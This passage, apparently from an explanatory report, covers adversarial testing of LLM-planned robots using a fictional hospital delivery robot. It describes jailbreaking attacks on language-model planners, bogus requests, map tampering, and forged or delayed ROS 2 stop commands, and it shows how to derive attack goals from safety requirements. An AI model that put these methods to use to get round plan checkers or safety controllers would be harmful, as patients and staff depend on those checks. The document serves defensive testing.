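# Red-Team and Penetration Testing of Robots That Plan: Designing the Tests and Using the Results as Safety Evidence

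## Robots that plan, and the kinds of adversarial test

A robot that plans works out which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal that a person has set. Most factory robots instead repeat movements that engineers have fixed in advance. That approach fails in homes and hospitals. Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) explain in their survey, *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, that the actions a goal requires vary so much with the state of the surroundings that nobody can write down the full behaviour beforehand, so software has to compute it each time.

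In an adversarial test, a person or program tries to make a system fail. Companies have long paid specialists to attack their computer networks this way. In a robot that plans, the plan is another target, because an attacker who can influence it may be able to cause physical harm without taking over the motors. The test results also matter to the people who must judge whether the robot is safe enough to use.

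### From sensing to action

The worked example from here on is a fictional hospital delivery robot, and all the figures for it are made up. It is a wheeled cabinet that carries samples, medicines and linen between wards at up to 1 m/s.

A nurse asks for a delivery in ordinary words, such as "take these blood samples to the laboratory." The robot's wheel sensors and its lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces, feed data into a world model. This is the software's record of the floor map, the robot's position, the zones that staff have closed, the doors, and any people and objects detected in the lidar data. The task planner, which in this robot is a large language model, uses the request and the world model to produce a sequence of actions, such as "go to ward 4, wait for loading, go to the laboratory, wait for unloading." The motion planner then computes the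 robot's path and speed for each action in turn.

*MPTP* (2021), a paper on robot navigation, precisely defines how the task planner and the motion planner connect. One function maps each state in the task plan to a set of physical positions, so "the robot is in the corridor" stands for every position inside the corridor. Another maps each action to collision-free motions, and each motion must begin where the previous one ended. This matters for safety because a single state in the task plan can cover many positions, some of which may be right in front of a fire door.

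Two further components act as barriers. One is the plan checker, which inspects a proposed plan against stated rules before the robot executes it. The hospital robot's checker is rule-based and rejects any plan that passes through a zone on the closed list or includes a wait of more than 60 seconds beside a fire door. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) covers other kinds of checker, which use formal logic, compute which physical states a plan could reach, or use a second language model to score plans for safety. SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), accepts, rejects or defers each request before any planning happens, then checks the plans for accepted requests.

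*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan checker called RoboGuard. A separate language model, which never receives the user's words, uses the designer's safety rules and the robot's world model to write formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually hold. An ordinary algorithm then checks the plan against the formulas and replaces it with a safe plan if it violates them. In tests on a robot whose planner ran on GPT-4o, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans executed under jailbreaking attacks, which are prompts written to get round a language model's safety training, from 92.3% to under 2.5%. The paper also proves that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, but acknowledges that this doesn't show the formulas match what the designer meant. Because the formulas depend partly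 on the world model, an error in that model can also make them wrong.

The other barrier is the safety controller, a separate, simple system that can slow or stop the robot whatever the planner outputs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general pattern. A complex main controller proposes a command, and a simpler mechanism lets it through unless it would be unsafe. In the paper's opening example, from May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn in an F-16, and a system of this kind rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The design is attractive because engineers can verify the simple part thoroughly, and verifying it gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. *Certified Control* (2021) adds that whatever lets the safety controller overrule the main one must be trustworthy too.

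The hospital robot's safety controller, which has no map, stops the wheels when something is within braking distance or when staff give a stop command.

### What makes each type of planner hard to test

A classical task planner searches over symbols. The designer lists the state variables (where the robot is, what it carries) and describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. In a toy example from Garrett and colleagues with a robot, a pizza and a book, five variables with 19 possible values between them produce 600 states. One more movable object would raise that to 4,000, so nobody tests every state of a real building.

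On the other hand, an engineer can read the action descriptions line by line, and the danger lies in those descriptions. If the designer forgot the precondition that a corridor must be open, the search can return a plan that goes through a closed corridor but is valid according to the description. Testing the search algorithm will not reveal the omission. The survey also covers only problems where the state of the world is completely known and actions always have their stated effects. An attacker may focus entirely on making those two assumptions false.

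Motion planners work in continuous space. The hospital robot's configuration is a point *q*, consisting of two floor coordinates and a heading. A function *F*(*q*) equals 1 where the robot touches nothing and 0 elsewhere, and the planner searches for a continuous path from start to goal along which *F* stays at 1. Exact algorithms exist, but the two most common methods either sample configurations, often at random, or optimise a trajectory numerically. Neither method can detect when no such path exists, so when the robot halts before a crowded corridor, testers may be unable to tell from the planner's failure whether there was a path. With random sampling, two runs of the same scene can also produce different paths, one of them closer to a patient.

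Planners built on language models are appealing largely because they need no hand-written list of preconditions and effects. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Text2Motion, which combines a language model with a library of learned skills and a geometric feasibility check. It succeeded on 82% of a set of difficult tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners. The other 18% failed with no attacker present. A failed task may not be dangerous, but testers should measure how often the planner fails without an attack before they attribute a failure to their attack.

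Such a planner accepts any sentence as input, so testers have no complete list of cases to work through. Its output can also vary for the same input. *LogicGuard* (2025) warns that the commercial models in its experiments give varying results even at low temperature, a setting meant to reduce randomness. One harmless answer to a hostile request is therefore weak evidence that the next will be harmless. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that safety training for language models is mostly about text, whereas the harm in a robot's action depends on where the robot is. Telling a robot to "wait here", for example, is harmless almost everywhere in a hospital, but not if the robot would block a fire door.

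Vision-language models also take camera images, so a notice taped to a wall can become part of the planner's input. Some robot models map instructions directly to motor commands, without producing an intermediate plan that a plan checker could inspect.

### Hazards, safety requirements and the safety case

A hazard is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm, even if it causes none under ordinary conditions. Hobbs and colleagues define safety as freedom from conditions that would lead to an unacceptable loss in a worst-case environment. A cabinet parked across a fire door is such a condition because it could keep people from escaping a fire.

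A safety requirement is a testable statement of what the robot must or must not do so that a hazard stays controlled. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, recommends statements of the form "the system should always" or "the system should never". The hospital robot has four:

- SR1: never enter a zone marked closed.
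- SR2: stay at or below 0.3 m/s within 1 m of a person.
- SR3: obey a staff stop command within 1 second.
- SR4: never block a fire door for more than 60 seconds.

Each of these forbids a specific event, so one recorded breach is enough to show that the robot does not always comply. But they are harder to apply than they look. Under SR2, for example, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² travels about 0.46 m while slowing from 1 m/s to 0.3 m/s, so it must start braking almost 1.5 m from a standing person. If someone steps out of a doorway 0.8 m ahead, a robot at full speed is in breach before it can react. Either the robot must pass every doorway slowly, or the testers must agree in advance how to count such cases.

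SR3 and SR4 can also conflict. A robot that obeys a stop command in front of a fire door will violate SR4 a minute later. Dstl makes the same point about road vehicles: standing still is safe in a parking space but unsafe on a level crossing. The safety controller cannot help here because it can only slow or stop the robot.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Passed tests are part of the evidence, but the Dstl guide says a safety case also needs negative evidence, which engineers gather by trying to make the system misbehave. The guide suggests that engineers who find none probably have not looked hard enough.

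### Harm without a malfunction

A robot that plans can be dangerous even when nothing is broken, because it can competently carry out a harmful plan. People usually picture a dangerous robot as one with a fault, such as a blind sensor or a jammed brake.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) gave a simulated car required checkpoints, restricted zones and a fuel budget, then corrupted the high-level commands that told it where to go. It ran 108 trials for each of six set-ups. The rate of restricted-zone violations was 0.31 with no protection. It was also 0.31 with a safety controller that watched for collisions and other immediate driving dangers, because driving into a forbidden zone need not involve a collision. A check that predicted where each command would lead, and compared the prediction with the mission's rules as well, cut the rate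 to 0.15 and raised mission success from about 0.44 to 0.73. The paper used its own benchmark and a preset list of faults, so an attacker who adapted to the check might well do better. The result still bears directly on SR1, which no collision monitor can enforce.

In that experiment the command itself was faulty. If the goal, the map or the perceived scene is false, the hospital robot can break its requirements even when every component works as specified.

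Suppose staff have closed ward 2 because of an infection, and someone has deleted the closure from the robot's map. The task planner proposes the short way through ward 2. The plan checker finds no closed zone on the route and approves it. The motion planner finds a clear path, the safety controller detects no obstacle, and the robot rolls into the ward. (SR1 has to mean closed by staff. If it meant closed on the robot's own map, this attack would count as compliance.)

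The goal can also be false. A bogus request sends the robot to collect a load at a point beside a fire door, where nobody is waiting. Loading normally takes 20 seconds, so the plan passes the check, and the robot stands there until somebody moves it. The scene can be false too, because software that tells people from objects in lidar data will make some errors even if it meets its specified accuracy. If it mistakes a patient for a linen trolley, the robot may pass half a metre from the patient at full speed. The safety controller does nothing because no collision is imminent, but the robot has broken SR2.

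In all these cases, every component would pass a test against its own specification. To find such failures, testers have to attack the whole chain through the routes an outsider could use to influence the plan. They also have to judge the outcome by what happened in the building rather than by the robot's own records, which may contain the falsehood that caused the harm.

### The kinds of adversarial test

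Requirements-based testing and formal verification are established methods that involve no attacker. In requirements-based testing, engineers set up conditions in which each requirement applies and record a pass or a fail. Formal verification works on a mathematical model of the system and either proves that no behaviour of the model breaks the requirement or produces a counterexample. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that formal verification is often impractical because it has to consider every possible execution, which scales badly, and large neural networks are generally too big for it. Formal verification is therefore far better suited to a small rule-based plan checker than to a language-model task planner.

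A penetration test is a search for exploitable weaknesses in software, hardware and communications within an agreed scope. The glossary entry *penetration testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several definitions. In the one from NIST's main catalogue of security controls, assessors try to defeat a system's security features under specific constraints. According to another, most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them alone.

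A red-team exercise starts with a stated harmful goal, and the testers may use any permitted route to it. The exercise also tests whether anyone detects the attack and how they respond. NIST's entry for *red team exercise* describes an attempt to compromise an organisation's missions under realistic conditions. Some writers use the term more loosely. Dstl, for example, uses it for any deliberate attempt by a team of people to break a system. The narrower sense is more useful here.

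*Red Teaming ROS Industrial*, by Mayoral Vilches, Apellaniz Aparicio and colleagues at the security company Alias Robotics, makes the same distinction for robots. The team attacked a largely simulated assembly line that ran on ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. According to a forum summary, *Red teaming ROS and ROS-Industrial packages*, their goals were to control or disrupt the network of ROS programs and to do the same to the robots. In the discussion below the summary, a team member explains that they never aimed to find as many flaws as possible, as a penetration test would. They still logged a large number of flaws along the way, so the two activities overlap in practice. The definitions are more useful than the results, because the company sells a protection product that featured in the exercise and a synthetic factory is a poor place to learn how real staff respond.

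In a failure search, the attacker is an algorithm, usually working in simulation. In Corso and colleagues' formulation, a disturbance *x* is a sequence of things the surroundings do to the robot, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in a sensor reading. The simulator turns *x* into a history of events *f*(*x*), and the algorithm looks for an *x* whose history breaks the safety requirement. Given a model of how probable each disturbance is, the same approach can look for the most likely failure or estimate the overall probability of failure. A search that finds no failures raises confidence but doesn't prove that none exist, because there are far too many possible histories to cover.

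| Method | Question asked | Who or what attacks | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based testing | Does the robot meet each requirement under the chosen conditions? | Nobody | A pass or fail for each test |
| Formal verification | Can any behaviour of the model break the requirement? | Nobody | A proof or a counterexample |
| Penetration test | Which weaknesses could an attacker exploit? | Testers, within an agreed scope | A list of weaknesses and what each one allows |
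| Red-team exercise | Can an attacker reach this harmful goal, and does anyone notice? | Testers, by any permitted route | The routes tried, whether they reached the goal, and how staff and systems responded |
| Failure search | In which situations does the robot break the requirement? | A search algorithm, usually in simulation | Failing situations, sometimes with a probability |

These methods would reveal quite different things about the hospital robot. A penetration test might find that the map server accepts changes from any device on the hospital's wireless network. A failure search might find that, even with no attacker involved, the robot gets stuck beside a fire door whenever two beds block the corridor. A red-team exercise could show whether the porter who saw the robot waiting for a load that never came found this odd enough to call someone.

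## Deriving attack goals from hazards and safety requirements

When testers choose attacks on the hospital robot, it works better to start with the possible harms than with the possible attackers, because the engineers know much more about the harms than about strangers' motives, which they would have to guess. The engineers list the robot's hazards, take the safety requirement that controls each one, and negate it to get an attack goal, which is the breach the testers will try to cause. They then ask who could want or cause that breach, and by which route.

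### From hazard to attack goal

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system can become dangerous. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) requires each hazard to describe a state of the whole system, so "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas also exclude the word "unsafe" from hazard descriptions because it hides the condition that engineers need to name. They suggest grouping the hazards if there are more than seven to ten.

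The hospital robot has one hazard for each of its four requirements. It may be inside a zone that staff have closed (SR1), move fast near a person (SR2), keep moving after staff tell it to stop (SR3), or block an escape route (SR4).

Leveson and Thomas derive safety constraints by inverting hazards, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". An attack goal inverts the requirement again, which gives back the hazard, but with the numbers that the requirement added. "The robot obstructs an escape route" is vague, but if the requirement allows the robot to stand in front of a fire door for at most 60 seconds, a tester with a stopwatch can confirm that it stood there for 61. In requirements engineering, van Lamsweerde's *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* set a precedent by extending a method for finding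 obstacles to a system's goals to cover malicious obstacles, or "anti-goals".

SR2 means that at every moment *t*, if the distance to the nearest person *d*(*t*) is at most 1 m, then the speed *v*(*t*) is at most 0.3 m/s. Its negation is that at some moment *d*(*t*) ≤ 1 m and *v*(*t*) > 0.3 m/s. Testers who instead try to make the robot speed past everybody take on a much harder task, and they learn little about SR2 if they fail.

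Negating a requirement can also expose gaps in it. If the robot stops half a second after a nurse's command, then drives off again because a new request has arrived, it is unclear under SR3 whether the robot has obeyed. The hospital has to settle this, and here it decides that obeying includes standing still until staff release the stop. Under SR4, a robot can wait 59 seconds at a fire door, roll away and come back for another 59 without a breach, though the cabinet is in the way for most of two minutes. An attack goal copied from SR4 would miss this, so testers should report any run that reaches the hazard without breaching the requirement.

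Some hazards have no corresponding safety requirement. *Boosting the hospital by integrating mobile robotic assistance systems* classifies the risks of hospital robots by the complexity of the surroundings, hygiene, contact with persons and with objects, flexibility of workflow, and autonomy. Going through these categories, the testers notice that nothing in SR1 to SR4 covers a blood sample that spoils in a stranded cabinet. They have no requirement to negate, so they report the omission to the hospital before the attacks begin.

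### How STPA finds unsafe decisions

Older hazard analysis methods mostly look for parts that break. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA also looks for unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. In one case from the STPA handbook, a Navy pilot carried out a planned test by aiming a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead and firing. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software, as designed, chose a missile in a better position, which was live. A robot that plans can also choose how to carry out a command.

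The analysts first draw the system as a set of control loops. Each controller sends commands, receives feedback, and keeps an internal picture of what it controls. For the hospital robot, commands pass from staff through the two planners to the wheels, and the task planner's internal picture is the world model.

For each command, the analysts then consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. Take "wait for loading":

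- The planner does not give the command when it should, and the robot drives away while a nurse's hands are in the cabinet.
- It gives the command in a harmful situation, such as beside a fire door.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order, so the robot waits in the corridor before it reaches the ward.
- The wait ends too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas claim that these four categories are provably complete. They also insist that each entry describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. An entry can therefore say "The planner orders a wait beside a fire door" but not "The planner orders a wait because it believes there is no door", since causes belong to the next step.

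In that step the analysts write scenarios that explain what could cause the unsafe command or keep the robot from carrying out a safe one. The fault may lie in the controller's reasoning, its feedback, the path from command to wheels, or the physical process (a wet floor, for instance). Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sorts scenarios into four classes by which parts of the control loop are good or unsafe, and starts with broad scenarios before refining them. This should make a team less likely to write many scenarios about false sensor data and none about a lost command.

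To include attackers, the handbook adds the question of how an adversary could cause the same problem at this point. Feedback and commands might be "injected, spoofed, tampered, intercepted, or disclosed". The security extension, STPA-Sec, uses the same idea. Its earlier steps hardly change, because a robot in a closed ward is dangerous whether an attacker or a careless porter deleted the closure.

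Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident causes that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the method, though, so an outside team would have to repeat the comparisons before a hospital relied on that claim. *An STPA safety analysis case study of a collaborative robot application* examined a robot arm on a mobile base but covered only one controller of the base, and an analysis that narrow can miss conflicts between controllers. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticizes STPA-Sec for leaving out security problems that don't affect safety, such as leaks of confidential data. Whether an analysis omits these problems depends partly on the analysts, since the handbook's sample list of losses includes the loss of sensitive information. The hospital still needs a separate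 test of how the robot protects patients' names.

### Unsafe outcomes that testers neglect

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) names collision risk, unstable motion and unsafe task execution as the dangers of adversarial attacks on planning. Testers should also include outcomes in which the robot does too little, acts too late, or leaves the problem to somebody else.

Engineers design robots to stop when a situation is unclear, which makes a needless stop easy to overlook and easy for an attacker to cause. A needless stop in an open corridor wastes a few minutes, but one in front of a fire door violates SR4.

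A plan can also be correct but arrive too late. If the motion planner needs 3 seconds to compute a path, a patient walking at 1 m/s will have moved 3 m by the time the robot starts to follow that path. An attacker could lengthen the delay by crowding the scene or sending the planner extra work, and every component's output would still be correct for the scene as it was when planning began.

When a robot cannot proceed and asks a person to take over, the handover can still fail, even if the designers count the request itself as a safe ending. The message may never arrive, a nurse who has had six false alarms that morning may ignore it, or the person who responds may not know that the robot has lost its position. A handover test therefore has to continue until a person has control and the hazard is gone.

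### Challenging the assumptions behind the list

Deriving attack goals this way depends on a hazard list, which will have gaps. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025), Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues from the University of Michigan and NASA's Johnson Space Center looked for such gaps systematically by having people and software question a planner's model, which consists of a set of states *S* and a set of actions *A*. They use "red team" to mean an organised challenge to assumptions by people and machines on the same side, with nobody playing a hostile attacker.

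Each round had three levels. Software first listed the possible transitions (*s*, *a*, *s*′), in which action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, so the team could rule out those that should never happen. It then turned each action's preconditions and expected effects into assumptions for the team to challenge. Finally, a scripted chatbot asked broader questions, such as whether independent sources listed failures in that domain. ChatGPT answered for the defending side and supplied the new states and actions. It offered many suggestions but was poor at turning them into usable changes, so one of the paper's authors narrowed them to between two and five per level.

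Challenging preconditions and effects would suit the hospital robot well. The expected effect of "wait for loading" is a loaded cabinet, which assumes that somebody comes to load it. The bogus pick-up beside a fire door attacks that assumption.

Sheetz and colleagues ran five rounds in each of eight domains, including a lunar habitat, house cleaning and vehicle maintenance. They then gave the resulting models to an ordinary symbolic planner and tested it on 50 tasks per domain, with randomly chosen failures in each starting state. The planner found plans for 350 of the 400 tasks, including all 50 in household assembly and repair but only 32 of 50 in a nuclear-attack scenario inspired by the film *The Iron Giant*. In a longer experiment on a Mars science mission, the models stopped improving around the sixth round, when the exercise became repetitive.

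A successful plan here means the model allowed a way around the failures the researchers had chosen. It is weaker evidence that the model contained every hazard that matters. The levelling-off is also ambiguous, because it may only mean that a scripted chatbot and ChatGPT stopped producing new ideas. The researchers want to bring in independent experts next.

They also tested two physical robots. When a robot detected a hazard, a simple statistical model trained on the exercise's output chose a protective action. NASA's iMETRO robot acted correctly in all seven trials of lunar-habitat work. It aborted one task when a person entered its workspace, and it asked for help in another when a sample fell out of reach. Valkyrie, a humanoid, succeeded in three of five household trials. It failed the other two because the lighting changed how colours appeared to its vision software, so it never detected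 the hazards. Twelve trials are too few to support a general success rate, but the failures are still useful to testers because an attacker may try to make a robot miss a hazard that it can handle.

### Six routes of influence

A route of influence is a way in which an attacker can affect what the planner decides. Six routes cover most robots that plan:

- Instructions: what people ask the robot to do, including false or misleading requests.
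- Objects and signs in the surroundings: real things that the sensors report accurately but that lead the planner astray, such as a row of parked beds or a printed notice.
- Sensor signals: false readings, for example a lidar echo from an obstacle that does not exist.
- Stored maps, goals and settings: the information that the robot keeps between tasks, such as the list of closed zones.
- Software and messages: the programs on the robot and in the hospital's systems, and the data that they exchange.
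- The learned model and its training data: any component whose behaviour comes from examples, including the language model and the software that recognises people.

The routes overlap, so testers classify each attack by where the attacker's influence first enters. For example, they list a real bed across the corridor under objects and a phantom bed in the lidar data under sensor signals.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) divides attack surfaces more finely, into twelve across five layers. It separates the user's current instruction from other text that the model reads while running, such as its history, retrieved documents and cached plans, and it treats false information from other robots as a separate surface. With four requirements, twelve surfaces would give 48 cells. The extra detail is hardly worth the work for a single delivery robot, but a hospital with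 a fleet should treat messages between robots as a separate surface, because one deceived robot could mislead the rest.

### Attackers and attack trees

Attackers differ in skill, access, money and the risks they will accept. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses these differences to decide which attacks a defender needs to worry about. The attacker description for the hospital robot covers a visitor who has a few minutes and can move furniture, a temporary worker with a staff login, and a criminal who has got into the hospital's network. It also includes a porter who deletes a closure to shorten the robot's trip, because he can cause the same breach as the criminal without wanting to hurt anyone.

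An attack tree puts the attack goal at the top and breaks it into the steps that lead to it. An OR node requires any one of its branches, while an AND node requires all of them. If each step has a cost, the cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest branch, and the cost of an AND node is the sum of its branches' costs.

Suppose the goal is to make the robot block a fire door for more than 60 seconds, and the testers estimate the attacker's preparation time in hours. A bogus request takes 2 hours to prepare: 1 to learn how staff word their requests and 1 to find an unlocked ward tablet. Trapping the robot between beds takes 4 hours: 3 to learn its timetable and 1 to place the beds. Moving a loading point on the map takes 31 hours: 30 to get into the map server and 1 to make the change. The goal therefore takes 2 hours, the time for the quickest of the three attacks. If the hospital puts badge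 readers on the tablets and finding an unlocked one then takes 20 hours, the bogus request takes 21 hours. The goal takes only 4, because the attacker can trap the robot between beds instead.

Schneier found that the parts of a system people worry about are often not the weak ones. People argued about the key length of encrypted e-mail, although recording what the victim typed was far easier. With a robot, testers may give all their attention to a clever prompt and overlook the beds standing in the corridor. An attack tree can contain only attacks that somebody thought of, so Schneier recommends giving it to another person to extend, over several months if necessary.

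### The hospital robot's 24 cells

Pairing the four requirements with the six routes gives 24 cells. In each cell, the testers record whether that route could cause a breach of that requirement. They first need a few more facts about the robot. Staff send requests from ward tablets, which they often leave unlocked. They give the stop command with a button on the cabinet or from a handset that uses the hospital's wireless network. Both stop signals go directly to the safety controller, which has fixed settings. The robot has no camera, so a printed sign cannot affect it.

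The testers strike out five cells in which the route cannot cause the breach. They defer two more because the company that trained the language model discloses nothing about its training data. They ask that company for its own evidence instead. A forged map update would produce the same false map as a deleted closure, so they merge those two cells.

Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists to catch it, since in the worst case the safeguard fails too. The cell for a route through a closed ward therefore stays in the table, even though the plan checker should reject any such route.

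That leaves 16 cells to rank, each scored as severity times opportunity. Severity is 3 for SR1, SR3 and SR4, where the worst case is a spreading infection, a robot that staff cannot stop, or a ward that people cannot leave. It is 2 for SR2, because the safety controller still brakes before most collisions. Opportunity is 3 if a visitor could attempt the attack, 2 if it takes a staff login or network access, and 1 if it takes special equipment or access to a supplier.

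Opportunity describes what the attacker needs and leaves out how likely an attack is. Leveson and Thomas warn that people are bad at estimating the probability of unusual events, and that real projects have wrongly dismissed plausible hazards as extremely unlikely. The scores only rank the cells, since nobody can show that a 9 is three times as bad as a 3.

| Route | SR1: closed zones | SR2: speed near people | SR3: stop command | SR4: fire doors |
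|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Keep (9): a request claims that the ward has reopened | Struck out: the task planner's actions do not set speed | Keep (9): a new request restarts the robot before staff release the stop | Keep (9): a bogus pick-up beside the door |
| Objects and signs | Keep (9): moved trolleys make one corridor look like another | Keep (6): the robot takes a patient leaning on a trolley for part of it | Struck out: an object can cover the button, but then nobody has given a command | Keep (9): beds trap the robot at the door |
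| Sensor signals | Below the cut (3): false echoes shift the robot's estimated position | Below the cut (2): false echoes hide a person | Struck out: the command does not pass through the sensors | Keep (3): a phantom obstacle halts the robot at the door |
| Stored maps, goals and settings | Keep (6): someone deletes the closure | Below the cut (4): someone raises the speed limit | Struck out: the safety controller has no map and fixed settings | Keep (6): someone moves a loading point beside the door |
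| Software and messages | Merged with the deleted closure | Below the cut (4): reports of nearby people arrive late | Keep (6): the handset's command arrives late or not at all | Keep (6): a forged stop command halts the robot at the door |
| Learned model and training data | Deferred: no access to the language model's training | Keep (2): wrong labels teach the software to overlook wheelchair users | Struck out: nothing between the command and the wheels is learned | Deferred: no access to the language model's training |

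Twelve cells score 4 or more, which is as many as the budget allows. None of them involves sensor signals or the learned model, because both need an attacker with special means. The testers had agreed beforehand to try every route at least once, so they replace the two cells that score 4 with the phantom obstacle and the wrong labels. (The false position also scores 3, but the moved trolleys already test what happens when the robot is wrong about where it is.) The testers can attempt the wrong labels because the manufacturer has agreed to open the training data for the software that recognises people.

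Each of the 12 attack goals keeps the number of its requirement so that testers can trace findings back to that requirement. Testers still have to set access levels and the number of attempts in the test plan. The table doesn't cover attacks that combine routes, such as deleting the closure and then sending a request that takes the robot through the ward. Testers can add such a combination to the attack tree as an AND node and file it under its first step.

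### How a poor scope betrays itself

Suppose a security company offers the hospital ten attack goals, six about stealing patients' data and four about making the robot say something offensive. None of them concerns motion, and all ten could be achieved while the robot's wheels were locked. Even if the robot resisted every attack, the hospital would learn nothing about SR1 to SR4. Each goal may still be worth testing, and *Safety in Embodied AI* does count privacy breaches among the real dangers of such systems.

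A company can quickly check each attack goal by asking where the robot is and how it is moving when the attack succeeds. If the company cannot answer, the goal probably came from a chatbot test. For example, "make the model ignore its rules" describes a step in an attack but not what the robot physically does as a result.

The hospital can find other faults by sorting the proposed goals into the table. If every entry falls in the instructions row, the testers probably know language models but little about robots. If every entry ends in a collision, the testers have overlooked that a robot can also cause harm by standing still. A table with no struck-out or deferred cells is also suspicious, because five of the cells describe attacks that cannot work on this robot.

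## Penetration testing the software and communications around the planner

Four of the hospital robot's 12 attack goals require an attacker to break into its software or communications. The four goals are to delete a ward closure, move a loading point to a spot beside a fire door, delay the stop command from the handset, and forge that command while the robot is in front of a fire door. A penetration test shows whether anyone could do this and which weaknesses would let them.

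The testers list the robot's parts, map the connections between them, search for weaknesses, confirm the serious ones under controlled conditions, and trace how each one affects the planner and then the wheels. They need the last step because confirming a weakness in a robot doesn't show whether it puts anybody in danger. Testers of an office network can often stop once they have confirmed a weakness, because the harm there is usually to data.

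### Listing the parts and connections

The inventory covers every computer, program version, user account, radio and outside service. For the hospital robot, that means the main computer (which runs the motion planner and the plan checker), the safety controller, the lidar, the ward tablets, the stop handset, the map server, the update service and the link to the language model. Attackers often get in through forgotten equipment. TechRadar's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* quotes the head of the security company Securin, who says attackers get into water utilities through equipment nobody knew was connected or passwords nobody changed.

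The testers then draw the connections and write beside each one who may send data over it, how the receiver checks the sender, and how a false message would change the robot's plans.

*Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) provides a checklist for this work. It divides a robot into four layers and gives, for each item, what to find out, why it matters and how to check it.

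- Physical: the ports and components that a person can reach. Testers open every door that has no lock, and even check whether the ventilation holes are wide enough to reach a port. They also check whether anyone would notice tampering. A broken seal only shows at the next inspection, while a tamper switch can raise an alarm at once.
- Network: the internal network that links the robot's own parts, and the external networks it joins, such as the hospital's wireless network. Testers look at logins, encryption, open services, the firewall between the two networks, and whether an attack triggers an alert.
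- Firmware: the software embedded in the robot, including its operating system and its middleware, which carries messages between programs. Testers check that the software still receives security updates and that the robot verifies the digital signature on an update before installing it. On the Nao and Pepper robots, earlier researchers had found a way round that check.
- Application: user accounts, access rights, passwords, outside software libraries, and the phone and web apps that control the robot. In one of the tests here, testers record a genuine command, send it again later and see whether the robot obeys.

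In an earlier framework, Shyvakov treated the internal network more leniently because ordinary users are not supposed to connect to it. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues argue for treating internal and external networks equally strictly, and later findings support them. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a four-legged robot whose internal router gives a network address to any device that someone plugs in. The hospital robot stands unattended in public corridors, so its ports should be tested just as strictly.

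Under the framework, testers disable a critical component, such as a proximity sensor, and the robot should stop immediately. This rule makes sense for preventing collisions but needs care in a hospital, because a visitor who covers or unplugs the sensor while the robot is beside a fire door would make it stop there and breach SR4.

### Messages between the robot's programs

The hospital robot runs ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System (ROS). Its software consists of many small programs called nodes. A node publishes messages on a named channel, or topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. For example, the lidar's node publishes distances, and the nodes that estimate position and plan motion receive them. Nodes usually exchange messages through a separate standard, the Data Distribution Service (DDS), and nodes on the same network find one another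 automatically.

ROS 2 doesn't check who is publishing unless engineers turn on its security options, so anyone who gets a laptop onto the right network can read the robot's messages and publish false ones. The older ROS had the same problem. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), an entry in a public database of software flaws, concerns MiR's mobile transport robots, which do much the same job as the hospital robot. The MiR robots exposed their ROS nodes on every network interface, including poorly secured wireless networks.

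Engineers set up the security options with a group of tools called SROS 2. Authentication gives nodes certificates and private keys so that others can check their identity. Access control uses a signed list of the topics each node may publish or read. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages, and an accompanying integrity check reveals any change made in transit.

All three options deal only with who sends a message and how it travels, so they don't stop a false message from a legitimate sender. For example, an intruder who takes over the node that supplies the map can send a false map with valid credentials. The options also don't ensure that messages arrive on time, and they don't cover anything that doesn't travel over ROS 2. In the hospital, that includes the tablets' requests, the map server's login page and the update service.

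Attackers can also target the SROS 2 keys. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sakib and colleagues, who stole keys through the software supply chain and used them to compromise an autonomous vehicle platform. It also cites Deng and colleagues, who found weaknesses in the architecture of SROS 2.

A permitted sender may also be able to crash or corrupt the program that receives its messages. A 2026 record on Vulners, a site that collects vulnerability reports, describes such a flaw in the ROS 2 navigation software, where a single malformed position message could corrupt the memory of the program that estimates the robot's position.

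Testers try to publish to a topic from a device without a certificate, then from a node that has a certificate but no permission for that topic. They also send badly formed messages from a node with every permission. If they run only the first test, they will learn little more than whether the system rejects devices without a certificate.

### Five places where an intruder could change the plan

An intruder rarely needs to touch the planner itself. Changing what it receives, or replacing the software around it, is enough.

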